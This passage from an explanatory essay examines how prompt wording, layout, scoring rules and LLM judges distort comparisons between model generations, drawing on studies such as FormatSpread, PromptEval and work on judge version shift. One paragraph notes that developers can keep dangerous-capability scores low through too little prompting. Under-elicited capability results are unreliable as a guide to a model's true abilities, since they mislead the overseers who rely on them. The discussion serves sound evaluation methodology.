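| Headline: 32 chains with fallback against five worked examples | 90.0 | 86.4 | 3.6 |
| Five worked examples for both | 83.7 | 86.4 | −2.7 |
| One direct answer for both | 84.0 | 84.2 | −0.2 |
| 32 chains and a plain vote for both | 85.0 | 87.3 | −2.3 |
| 32 chains with fallback for both | 90.0 | 87.3 | 2.7 |

Gemini Ultra was ahead under only one of the four matched methods, the same one that took it past the MMLU paper's estimate of 89.8% for human experts. Reasoning alone added one point to Gemini Ultra's direct score, and the fallback rule added another five. GPT-4 gained 3.1 points from reasoning and nothing more from the fallback.

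On the best-prompt view, Google's conclusion was still right. Each model's highest score in the table is the one with 32 chains, and Gemini Ultra leads by 2.7 points. But Google had searched for prompts for both models and had an incentive to work harder on its own. Later that month, Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, published the results of a similar effort on GPT-4. *Steering at the Frontier* describes how Microsoft adapted Medprompt, a method for medical questions that combines selected examples, step-by-step reasoning and voting. GPT-4 scored 89.1% with five calls per question and 89.56% with twenty. After Microsoft added simpler prompts and a rule for combining the answers, GPT-4 reached 90.10%, against 90.04% for Gemini Ultra. The whole effort took "just a couple of days".

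Google's smaller model, Gemini Pro, scored 79.1% on MMLU with eight reasoning chains, 9 points more than the 70% listed for GPT-3.5 with five examples. With five examples, Gemini Pro scored 71.8%. *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (2023), an independent test, found that it scored slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Unequal effort

A prompt search cannot rule out the existence of a better prompt, so the best score it finds, even with luck removed, is a lower bound on the model's true maximum. This is acceptable for a safety test, because the tester cares about one model and further searching can only bring the bound closer to the truth. Measuring progress, however, means subtracting one lower bound from another, and the result can be wrong in either direction. The usual complaint is that it is too large because the tester searched harder on the new model, but it can also be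 too small if users have spent two years finding good prompts for the old model and the new one came out last week.

Supporters of best prompts reply that evaluators can put equal effort into each model. Aali and colleagues gave every model the same two search programs, with 16 trials in one and 13 in the other. An evaluator can also try each new method on the older model, as Microsoft did with GPT-4. Some models are easier to prompt than others, so equal effort does not guarantee that both searches end equally close to the maximum, but it does stop a tester from producing a gain simply by working longer on one model.

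Giving both models the prompt that works best for the older one can bias the comparison against the newer one. *From Medprompt to o1*, a follow-up to the Medprompt work, found that OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview, without special prompting, largely outperformed GPT-4 with Medprompt. Worked examples, a central part of Medprompt, made o1-preview perform worse, so including them in both models' prompts would have understated its gain over GPT-4.

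Developers also choose their own settings, and Aali and colleagues warn that their own findings could encourage people to tune prompts for leaderboards. They suggest that evaluators standardise the families of prompts or report how extensively they searched for prompts. Microsoft recommends keeping results from simple prompts as a baseline, which would at least let readers see how much the elaborate method added. A stricter approach would have developers submit their preferred prompts and an outside tester run them on questions the developers have not seen.

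In tests for dangerous capabilities, developers have the opposite incentive, because a low score makes it easier to release a model. A developer can get a low score by doing too little prompting, and a rule that only let developers pick their own settings would allow this. The EU code requires state-of-the-art elicitation, which is meant to prevent this. The Future of Life Institute lists practices that developers already report, including flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and, in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds.

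## The case for many prompts instead of one

Testers who give every model the same prompt and testers who look for each model's best prompt both publish scores based on one prompt per model. An equally careful tester would have written a different prompt and published a different score. Supporters of using many prompts think testers should not report a result from a single prompt, just as pollsters should not report a poll of one person.

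On this view, the proper result is the whole distribution of a model's scores over the prompts a reasonable tester might use. The simplest summary is the average, which gives a gain of 5 points for the invented laboratory and avoids the luck that inflates a best score. In *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) also suggest the median for typical performance, the 95th percentile for what an expert prompt writer could get, and the 5th percentile for what a newcomer might get.

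### Spaces, colons and capital letters

The best-known evidence comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduces FormatSpread, a tool that finds a model's best and worst scores over many equivalent layouts of the same prompt.

The tool starts from a small grammar that defines which layouts are equivalent. In a layout such as "Passage: [text] || Answer: [text]", each field has a label, a separator and a slot for the text. The tool can change the separators, the spacing, the capitalization of the labels and the numbering of options, for instance by replacing (A) with [I], but it may not swap a label for a synonym. Other rules exclude unnatural layouts, such as one with a line break after every label but none between the fields.

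FormatSpread then draws a sample of layouts and searches it using a limited number of model answers. It keeps an estimate of each layout's accuracy and of how uncertain that estimate is. In every round it draws one plausible value per layout from these estimates, runs the layout with the highest value on a small batch of questions, and updates its estimate. Promising layouts get most of the questions, but little-tested ones are still tried occasionally. Half the answers go to finding the best layout and half to finding the worst, and the difference between their scores is the spread. With 320 layouts and 51,200 model answers, this method came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the answers equally among the layouts gave an error of up to 4 points.

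Sclar and colleagues varied the prompt layout on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks while keeping the worked examples the same. With only ten random layouts per task, the median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 points. The gap reached 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B, and a wider search over 320 layouts found a gap of almost 88 points for LLaMA-2-70B. On a task about stereotypes in short passages, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Guessing among the four answers would have given 25%, so ignorance alone can't explain the 4.3%, and the scoring rule may be partly responsible.

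Later papers usually quote the 76-point spread, but the median better represents a typical task. Spreads are also a poor basis for comparing studies, because a spread can only grow as testers add layouts. Going from 10 layouts to 20 would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of the tasks.

The more important result for comparing models is that different layouts worked well on different models. If one layout beat another on one model, it also did so on a second model in only 56% to 61% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. (Random error pulls this figure towards 50%, since many layouts score almost the same.) Changing the layout for both models could even reverse which one scored higher. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points under one layout, there was a 14% chance that the other would lead by at least 2 points under a different one.

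### Rephrased instructions

In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models on 39 tasks while varying the wording of the instructions, which FormatSpread leaves unchanged. For 25 of the tasks, they had GPT-3.5 write about 200 paraphrases per task, then removed the faulty ones by hand.

One task in the study by Mizrahi and colleagues was to write a word without a given letter. Changing "excludes" to "lacks" in one instruction raised Flan-T5-XL's score from 19% to 81% and lowered the smaller Flan-T5-large's from 54% to 12%. The scores are consistent with a test of 26 questions, one for each letter of the alphabet, so each is uncertain by about 10 points either way, but both changes are much larger than that. On 15 of the 25 tasks, the study also found two valid paraphrases under which the models ranked in mostly opposite orders. These pairs were the most extreme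 of the almost 20,000 that 200 paraphrases make, so the result is less striking than it sounds.

They concluded that someone building a product around one fixed prompt should compare models by their best scores, while a developer presenting a new model should report the average. The two measures can differ greatly. On a rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for first place with a best score of 74%, but they averaged only 17% and 15% over all the paraphrases.

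Running hundreds of prompts on every question is expensive, and Polo and colleagues designed a method called PromptEval to avoid most of the cost. Imagine a grid with 100 prompt templates as rows and all the questions of a benchmark as columns. PromptEval runs a small share of the cells, chosen so that every template and every question gets about the same number of runs. It then fits a simple form of item response theory, with the templates in the role of test-takers:

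P(correct answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

Here θ is how well the template works and β is how hard the question is. PromptEval fills the empty cells with the predicted probabilities, averages each row to get a score for each template, and then finds the median or any other percentile of those scores. On MMLU it estimated the distribution over 100 templates with about as many runs as it takes to test two templates in full. Estimating extreme percentiles takes more runs than estimating the median.

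The basic model assumes that a good template raises the log-odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question. Sadrieh found that templates often help on some questions and hurt on others, which contradicts this assumption. The error may largely average out over a whole benchmark, but the model's predictions for single questions are less reliable.

Polo and colleagues tested 15 models with 100 templates on MMLU and found much less sensitivity to the prompt than Sclar and colleagues had found on their tasks. Averaged over all 57 subjects, scores varied fairly little between templates, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. Within single subjects, the typical spread was still around 10 points. High and low results in different subjects evidently cancel to a large extent, so using many prompts matters less for a broad average than for a score in a single subject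 such as law or chemistry.

### Rewording the questions themselves

A newer study, *The Wording Effect* (Thakur, An and colleagues, August 2026), goes further by rewriting each question. It used 500 problems each from the benchmarks GSM8K (grade-school maths), MATH-Hard (harder maths) and MMLU. One language model wrote about 20 new versions of each problem, for example in a more polite tone, with different names or as a story about a farmer. A second model threw out versions that changed the correct answer. Eight models with public weights and at most 34 billion parameters then answered every version, and another model marked the answers.

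Rewording changed results in both directions. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems. It got 99.2% of them right in at least one version, but only 38.2% right in every version. Across all models and benchmarks, the gap between these last two measures averaged 74.7 points.

Phi-4's 38.2% score on GSM8K counts a problem as failed if the model failed any version of it, so no single wording produced that score. A model with an independent 95% chance on each of 21 versions would get all 21 right only 34% of the time. The effects of single kinds of rewording are more informative. The models lost 11.7% of their correct answers when the problem had extra white space, and 48.9% when it was turned into a series of smaller questions.

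Some of that loss may come from faulty rewordings. The paper's example is a problem about the total thickness of four books. The paper prints only part of the reworded version, and that part asks for several thicknesses without giving any. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, which may have been correct. Thakur and colleagues did not compare the model that checked the rewordings with human judges. When they used other models to write, check and mark the versions, the share of problems lost to rewording fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%, although the tested models stayed in nearly the same order of fragility.

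The study also reports that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while the weakest often gain more than they lose. Much of this happens because scores can't go below 0 or above 100. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on GSM8K, so it could gain at most 6.6 points, while Mistral-7B scored 9.0% on MATH-Hard and could lose at most 9. The same limits would complicate a test of honesty or flattery on which most models score near 0 or 100, since a new wording could move those scores far in only one direction.

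Unlike Sclar and colleagues, Thakur and colleagues found that largely the same prompt changes hurt performance across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between models. The two results are compatible if convoluted or incomplete questions are harder for every model, while punctuation affects each model differently. A matched comparison removes most of the effect that models share, but not the effects specific to each model.

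### Why sixteen prompts are better than one

In the invented example, the matched gain averages 5 points, but the interaction between model and prompt raises it to 8 under prompt A and lowers it to 2 under prompt B.

Now suppose that over all reasonable prompts the matched gain varies with a standard deviation of 4 points. A tester who draws one prompt at random has a typical error of 4 points from this source alone. Averaging over n independently drawn prompts reduces the error to

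4 / √n

so 4 prompts leave an error of 2 points and 16 leave 1. If the true average gain is 5 points and the gains follow a bell curve, about one single-prompt test in ten will show the newer model behind.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a paper on planning benchmarks, puts the smallest difference that a tester can reliably detect between two systems at about

1.96 × √(2σ²)

where σ² is the error variance of each system's score. In the example, √(2σ²) is 4 points with one prompt, so the smallest detectable gain is 7.8 points. With 16 prompts it is 2.

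Adding questions does not reduce this error. If a model scores 70% on 10,000 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions is less than half a point, but the 4 points from the choice of prompt remain. Messing (2026) points out in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that the usual confidence intervals become more misleading as a benchmark grows, because they shrink around a score that still depends on one prompt.

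A standard deviation of 4 points is close to the median that Sclar and colleagues found over 500 layouts, but their figure is for one small model's scores on single tasks, not for the gain between two models. If two models' scores each have a standard deviation of 4 points and a correlation of r, the matched gain (the difference between their scores on the same prompt) has a standard deviation of 4 × √(2(1 − r)) points. This is 4 points when r is 0.5 and 5.7 when r is 0. Messing found much less variation on MMLU, where accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% over four prompts, and all effects involving the prompt together accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the estimated score. With so little variation, one prompt is nearly enough to measure any gain large enough to be worth announcing.

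### Generalizability theory

The general form of this calculation comes from educational testing. Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus a single error. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and his colleagues set out in 1972, splits the error by source. NCME's *An Overview of Generalizability Theory* (2025) illustrates this with a writing exam, where a pupil's mark depends partly on the essay topic and partly on the grader. The examiner specifies which topics and graders would have been equally acceptable, then estimates how well a mark from a few of them predicts the average over all of them. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, list generalizability theory as one of the field's three main frameworks, alongside classical test theory and item response theory.

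For AI tests, the models take the place of the pupils, and the prompts and questions take the place of the topics and graders. The work has two stages. In the first, the evaluator runs several models on several prompts and questions and estimates how much variance comes from each source. The second stage uses these estimates to plan the real test. In the version given by Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, with prompts in place of graders, the error that can change the order of the models is

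σ²(model × prompt) / n_p + σ²(model × question) / n_q + σ²(rest) / (n_p × n_q)

where n_p and n_q are the numbers of prompts and questions. Each source of error shrinks only when the tester adds more of the thing that causes it.

In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, Kishore (2026) gives an example with simulated data in which language models grade 120 emails by learners of English. Repeated runs of one model with one prompt agreed closely, with coefficients of 0.91 to 0.94. The generalizability coefficient, the share of variance due to real differences between the emails, was much lower when other prompts and grading models counted as equally acceptable.

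| Prompts | Grading models | Runs | Gradings per email | Generalizability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0.88 |

Running the same prompt five times takes more compute than running four different prompts once each, and it gives a less reliable score. Testers who run one prompt many times may therefore be wrong to present close agreement between the runs as evidence that the score is reliable.

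Under the theory, adding prompts is not always the best choice. In Messing's MMLU experiment, the plan was to use all the available questions before adding a second prompt, because differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance. Extra prompts helped only after that, and with large budgets they cut the error to about half that of the one-prompt test.

Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook makes two claims about prompts that seem to conflict. A simulation in its reliability chapter shows that prompt effects largely cancel between models on a long, fixed benchmark. Its *Conclusion* says that the variation due to prompts and human graders is often larger than the differences between models. The simulation treats a new prompt as a change in question difficulty, which leaves little room for models to react differently. The claim in *Conclusion* is most plausible for close rivals on a leaderboard,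 which may be a point apart, and less plausible for successive generations that are 10 or 20 points apart.

### Problems with the average

The formula 4 / √n assumes that the tester draws prompts at random from all the reasonable ones, but nobody has a list of those. FormatSpread samples from separators its authors chose, including tabs and the string "<sep>", and Mizrahi and colleagues used whatever GPT-3.5 wrote. Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose the set. Kishore warns that near-identical paraphrases make the error look too small, while paraphrases that alter the task make it look too large. He recommends six to ten wordings that two experts have confirmed to be equivalent. With only four prompts, his 95% interval for the variance between prompts ran from 0.016 to 0.996, which is too wide for planning.

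Paraphrases are also seldom independent. If one model writes all of them from the same original instruction, they share its quirks, and averaging can't remove what they have in common. With a correlation of r between the prompts' errors, the error of the average is

4 × √((1 + (n − 1)r) / n)

| Number of prompts | Error if independent | Error if r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
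| 16 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| 64 | 0.5 | 2.2 |

When prompts are that correlated, going from 16 to 64 gains almost nothing. A few prompts written independently by different people would probably help more than a hundred generated by one model.

Those who favor scoring each model on its best prompt object that an average across prompts includes ones nobody would keep using. Mizrahi and colleagues' small test of four early OpenAI models supports this objection. The benchmark's original instructions beat the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases, and for davinci they did so by an average of 21 points.

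Bad prompts can distort a gain as well as a score. Suppose the invented laboratory adds a clumsy prompt C, on which the older model scores 20 and the newer one 65. The average matched gain rises from 5 points to 18, mostly because the newer model handles one odd prompt better. That improvement helps people who write clumsy prompts, but it is little evidence of better knowledge or reasoning. The median of the three gains is 8, so reporting the median with the range would at least show that one prompt had distorted the average.

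Cost is a smaller obstacle than it was. FormatSpread tested GPT-3.5 on 320 layouts for under $10 per task on average, and PromptEval needs the equivalent of two to four ordinary runs. Still, doubling the cost matters when one run of a reasoning model is expensive, and Thakur and colleagues suggest using their method only for occasional audits.

The most serious limit is that an evaluator can average over only some changes to a prompt. Messing requires all the prompts to have the same task, answer format, scoring method and level of reasoning, because otherwise they may not measure the same thing. This excludes many of the changes that confuse comparisons between generations, such as the switch from completions to letters or from direct answers to step-by-step reasoning. For example, the gain from Llama 2 7B to Llama 3 8B on ARC-Challenge was more than three times as large with letters as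 with completions. An average of the two gains would describe neither test, so an evaluator should report them separately.

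## Is the prompt effect in the model or in the scoring?

In mid-2023, many ChatGPT users believed GPT-4 had become worse since its release, and a study seemed to confirm this. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared GPT-4's March and June versions on the same prompts. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests without any edits to the code fell from 52% to 10%. Its accuracy at telling prime from composite numbers fell from 84% to 51%.

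Either the model gave worse answers or the scoring program missed good ones. The same doubt arises when a reworded prompt lowers a score. As shares of all answers,

measured score = correct answers − correct answers marked wrong + wrong answers marked right

A tester can tell these apart by marking the same outputs again with a different method, as Verma did with three extraction rules.

### Code fences and prime numbers

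The programming test used 50 easy problems from the practice site LeetCode. The prompt asked for code only. The June version put its code inside code fences, the triple backticks that make a chat window display text as code, so LeetCode's checker could not run it. Chen and colleagues then removed everything except the code and ran it again.

| Version | Passed as written | Passed after removing other text |
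|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

So GPT-4's 42-point fall came entirely from the scoring. The June version solved 35 of the 50 problems and the March version solved 26, but 50 problems are too few to establish an improvement.

The paper's first version lacked this check. In AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University objected that the newer model's attempt to be helpful had counted against it. They also objected that all 500 numbers in the first version's mathematics test were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. GPT-4's accuracy on these numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, according to The Decoder's *Study shows evidence of degradation in ChatGPT's performance since March*. Narayanan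 and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called almost all of them prime, while the June version called almost all of them composite. They concluded that both versions were guessing, and that the model's behaviour had changed but its capability had not.

This criticism does not explain away the fall from 84% to 51%, which comes from a revised test with 500 primes and 500 composites. The new composites were much easier than Narayanan and Kapoor's, which excluded every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from a range where about 95% of composites have such a factor, so the March version could recognize some of them by spotting a small factor, such as 2 in 16,450.

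The June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step and showed no checking, so its answers averaged 3.9 characters, down from 638 in March. Those answers were wrong, so a better scoring rule would not have helped. Without the instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. Accuracy fell by 8.6 points without the instruction and 32.9 points with it, a format-by-generation interaction of about 24 points that is not due to scoring. Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) later argued that testers needed slightly different prompts to bring out the capability.

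GPT-3.5's March version is harder to classify. It tended to write "No", then work through the steps and conclude that the number was prime, but the scoring counted the initial "No" as the answer.

### Replacing the matching rule with a judge

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that scoring causes much of the prompt sensitivity that earlier studies had attributed to the models. They tested four small models with public weights (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). They used 12 prompt templates for each of six benchmarks. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, the templates differed in their instructions, option labels and requested form of reply.

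They scored the models in two ways. The conventional method depended on the benchmark. For multiple choice, it compared the probabilities of the options. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, it counted the words the answer shared with a reference answer. For MATH, a set of mathematics problems, it extracted the final expression and checked whether it was equivalent to the correct one. The other method used an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the question, the reference answer and the model's reply, and judged whether the reply matched the reference.

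On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's accuracy ran from 25% to 90% across the templates when the options' probabilities decided the answer, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the judge's range as 17 points, but twelve scores with such a small standard deviation cannot spread that far, so this is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

Hua and colleagues also measured how well the templates agreed on the order of the models, using Spearman's rank correlation:

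ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (K(K² − 1))

Here K is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks under two templates. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. With four models, swapping two that are adjacent in the ranking gives 0.8. The table shows the average over all pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Models | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
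| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

With all seven models included, the judge's figures for the three multiple-choice benchmarks rise to between 0.90 and 0.95. Much of that rise probably comes from adding commercial models that are clearly stronger than the other four. The four-model figures are the fair comparison. On GPQA-Diamond, the four-model agreement is 0.50, which still leaves the order of the models quite uncertain.

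The multiple-choice results also mix changes in how the answer is obtained and how it is marked, because the models wrote an answer for the judge but not for probability scoring. Five of the twelve templates ask for the choice inside a phrase such as "I have chosen option", so an option's letter is not what the model would naturally write next. A low score there means the tester obtained the answer badly, not that the marking missed a correct one. NarrativeQA gives cleaner evidence about marking, because its word-counting rule gives "Fifty years" only half marks when the reference answer is "50 years".

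Some prompt sensitivity remained when people scored the answers. Three students judged 600 answers per benchmark, which came from one model answering 50 questions under each of 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the model was either right under every template or wrong under every template. On GPQA-Diamond the figure was only 52%. Hua and colleagues conclude from this that templates matter very little. That is fair for average scores, but on about a quarter of the questions, whether the model was right still depended on the template.

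Switching from conventional scoring to the judge shrank the gap between two older models' average scores from 24 points to 7. Llama 2 7B Chat's average rose from 37% to 56%, and its standard deviation across prompts fell from 14.1 points to 1.8. Mistral 7B's average rose only from 61% to 63%.

### How much scoring explains, task by task

Scoring errors can be large even when every model gets the same prompt. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end each reply with "Final answer:" and their answer. They compared a matching rule's marks with those of a large judge model, which agreed with human markers 97.5% of the time. The table shows how many points the rule added or removed for some of the models.

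| Model | Multiple choice | Answers from a passage | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −23.3 | −21.0 | −5.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | −1.1 | −18.4 | −30.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.1 | −28.7 | −10.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | −7.0 | −29.7 | −15.2 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −23.8 | −25.1 | −10.3 |

Llama 3 70B lost nearly all of its 30 points in mathematics because the scoring rule could not find an answer in the requested form. Gemma 3 27B followed the requested form almost perfectly on the passage questions and still lost 29 points, often because its answers were wordier than the reference answers.

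Using the same prompt and scoring rule for two models does not cancel these errors. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, the rule overstates the larger model's advantage by 22 points on multiple choice and understates it by 25 points on mathematics. These models differ in size, not generation, but similar errors could arise if a new generation presents its answers differently.

Leading models still lose points because of how their answers are parsed. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), a contest based on linguistics olympiad problems, compares answers with the reference line by line, so one missing line can cause a whole set of correct answers to be marked wrong. Better parsing raised Claude Opus's score from 61.0 to 75.1 and GLM-5.2's from 30.5 to 45.0, while models whose output was already clean gained nothing.

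Scoring rules can also produce errors in a model's favour. Berriche and colleagues point out that a simple rule may pick up a letter that the model only mentioned while reasoning. Correcting just one kind of error can therefore create a new bias. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a test of twelve models on Indian financial regulation, DeepSeek-R1-Distill came last under strict matching. A judge then reviewed the rejected answers and accepted 93 of the model's 99, which lifted it into a tie for first place. But this review could only add marks, and when the judge marked every answer instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro led.

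How much of the format effect is scoring, then, depends on the task:

- **Multiple choice scored by probability:** nearly all of the variation in average scores can disappear when the model writes its answer and a judge reads it, although part of this comes from letting the model write. On hard questions such as GPQA's, the ranking stays unstable.
- **Short answers in free text:** scoring explains a large part, since agreement on NarrativeQA rose from 0.59 to 0.87.
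- **Mathematics:** scoring explains almost nothing if the rule finds the answer and recognises equivalent expressions, as on MATH. A rule that depends on a set phrase can still cost a model 30 points.
- **Prompts that change how the model works:** better marking cannot recover reasoning that never took place, as with GPT-4 and the prime numbers.

Other studies confirm that part of the effect is in the model. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) counted the answers that its program could not read and found too few to explain the differences between its prompt settings. In *Capacity, Not Format* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89.3% and 88.7% on hard mathematics when they could reason freely, but their scores diverged sharply when the prompt imposed a format.

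*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) makes a larger claim. It reports that rewording only the correct option raised accuracy on easy science questions by about 8% for a small model and 14% for two larger ones. The researchers used the highest-scoring paraphrase of each correct option. Choosing paraphrases by score would help even a model that was guessing, so these figures are an upper limit on how much knowledge the original wording hid.

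### The judge has a prompt too

A judge is a language model, so its verdicts may depend on the wording of its own instructions. Hua and colleagues tried a second judge model, GPT-4o mini, and got nearly the same results, but did not test other wordings of the judge's prompt.

In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewording a judge's prompt changes its judgments. They took established judge prompts, had a model write four new versions of each, and checked with human annotators that all five versions asked for the same task. Five judge models used these prompts on 12 datasets. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a judge's agreement with itself was 0.89 when it ran the same prompt repeatedly. Across the five wordings, agreement fell to 0.24 by the paper's overall figure, or 0.40 by the average of its results for single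 tasks. Agreement was 0.80 for people who received the same rewordings.

Rewording the prompt could also change which model ranked first. When judges rated the correctness of four models' answers to reading questions from 1 to 5, the rank positions changed in 43.3% of comparisons between prompts. GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third, and a Qwen model anywhere from first to last. On one set of dialogues, the order never changed. Each test used only 100 answers, so closely matched models could easily switch ranks.

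The 43.3% figure does not refute Hua and colleagues, because scoring on a five-point scale involves subjective judgment that matching against a reference answer does not. For example, a judge must decide whether an incomplete answer deserves a 3 or a 4. On yes-or-no questions, the verdict from the original prompt matched the consensus of all five prompts in 94.7% of cases, compared with 44.0% on the wider scales. But the 94.7% figure overstates the judges' consistency, because these questions asked about qualities such as whether a reply was interesting, and judges that nearly always answer "yes" will often agree by chance. After a correction for chance, agreement on these questions was only 0.21.

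Pooling the five verdicts seemed to help. On one dataset, the correlation with human scores was 0.42 for the original prompt, 0.54 for the average of all five, and 0.63 for scores that more than half of the prompts agreed on. But the last method drops every answer without a majority score, and those are probably the hardest to judge. When Subasic and colleagues put these answers back with their average scores, the method did worse than plain averaging on two of three datasets. Averaging is therefore the safer choice, though it requires five verdicts per answer instead of one.

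### When a new judge replaces the old one

Developers retire models, and testers tend to upgrade their judges. If an old judge scored the older model and a new judge scored the newer one, the measured gain includes any difference between the judges.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured such differences by having old and new versions of three judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. They describe a judge's score for a proposal x as

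s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b)

where z(x) holds the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight it gives to each, b is its general leniency, and g turns the result into a score. An update can change b, w or g, and each change needs a different remedy.

| What changes | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency (b) | Qwen 3.6 scored proposals about 0.3 standard deviations higher than Qwen 3.5 | Adjust the scores |
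| Weights (w) | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Score everything again, or keep the old judge |
| Conversion to a score (g) | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score | Do not use the new judge |

Mistral Small 3.2 still wrote a specific critique of each proposal before scoring it, but it gave nearly all of them the same score. Its average score was higher than its predecessor's, so a tester who looked only at averages would have concluded that the new judge was more generous.

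Newer judges were not consistently stricter or more lenient. But GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 standard deviations on the main set of proposals, enough to hide a real improvement if the newer judge were used to mark the newer model. The surest protection is to keep the old model's answers and have one judge mark both the old and new answers. A judge with public weights also cannot change without notice. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small judge with public weights that agreed with their reference marks on 98.5% of MMLU answers, compared with 88.1% for the matching rule.

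### Anchors with frozen human labels

Companies that monitor an AI product continuously cannot always re-mark every answer. If the judge's marks fall, either the product has become worse or someone has changed the judge. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, distinguishes these cases with anchors, a fixed set of old answers that people have already marked. The current judge re-marks one anchor at regular intervals. Changes to the product cannot affect the anchors, so if the gap between the judge's marks and the human marks changes, the judge must have changed.

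Random variation moves the gap a little every time, and Li handles this with a running bet that the judge has changed. The stake starts at 1, and after each anchor it becomes

new stake = old stake × (1 + λ × (usual gap − latest gap))

where λ is the size of the bet, which depends only on earlier results. This version bets that the judge has become harsher, and a second one bets on leniency. If the judge has not changed, the expected stake stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100. Li ran ten such bets on ratings of AI assistants' replies, one in each direction for five qualities, so the chance of any false alarm was at most 10% however long the monitoring lasted. An ordinary significance test, repeated after every anchor, raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed.

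Li tested the method on a real switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raised most scores by no more than 0.07 on a 0-to-1 scale. With 200 anchors, and one re-marked for every five new items, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on the assistants' replies and in 50 of 60 runs on a set of summaries. With 50 anchors re-marked a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 7% of runs.

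Giving the same judge a stricter prompt was a harder test, because it made the product look worse. At the most patient setting, the method flagged the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the replies and in all 120 on the summaries. In half of those runs, the product had also become worse. The method flags only the judge in such cases, so the tester still has to check the product separately.

Anchors also need to resemble the answers the judge will mark. Gemma 4 was 0.30 standard deviations stricter than Gemma 3 on Zhang and Yang's anchors but only 0.11 stricter on the wider set of proposals, a difference small enough to be chance. Adjusting all the scores by the anchor figure would have overcorrected them.

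## Do newer models react to prompts differently from older ones?

A single fixed prompt can measure progress between two model generations only if changing the format helps both about equally. Studies disagree about whether it does, partly because they vary very different things, from the punctuation around a question to whether the model can reason before answering.

### Five prompts for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o

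*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compared three pairs of models, each with an older and a newer model from the same developer. The models wrote Python functions taken from real software projects, and automatic tests checked whether the code worked. Each model tried every task three times with each of five prompts. The table shows how many of the 195 tasks each of the two OpenAI models solved, averaged over the three runs.

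| Prompt | What it adds to the task | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | Matched gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | Only a request for one block of code | 81.7 | 82.7 | +1.0 |
| Few-shot | Two worked examples | 90.0 | 85.0 | −5.0 |
| Chain of thought | A request to reason step by step | 80.7 | 81.0 | +0.3 |
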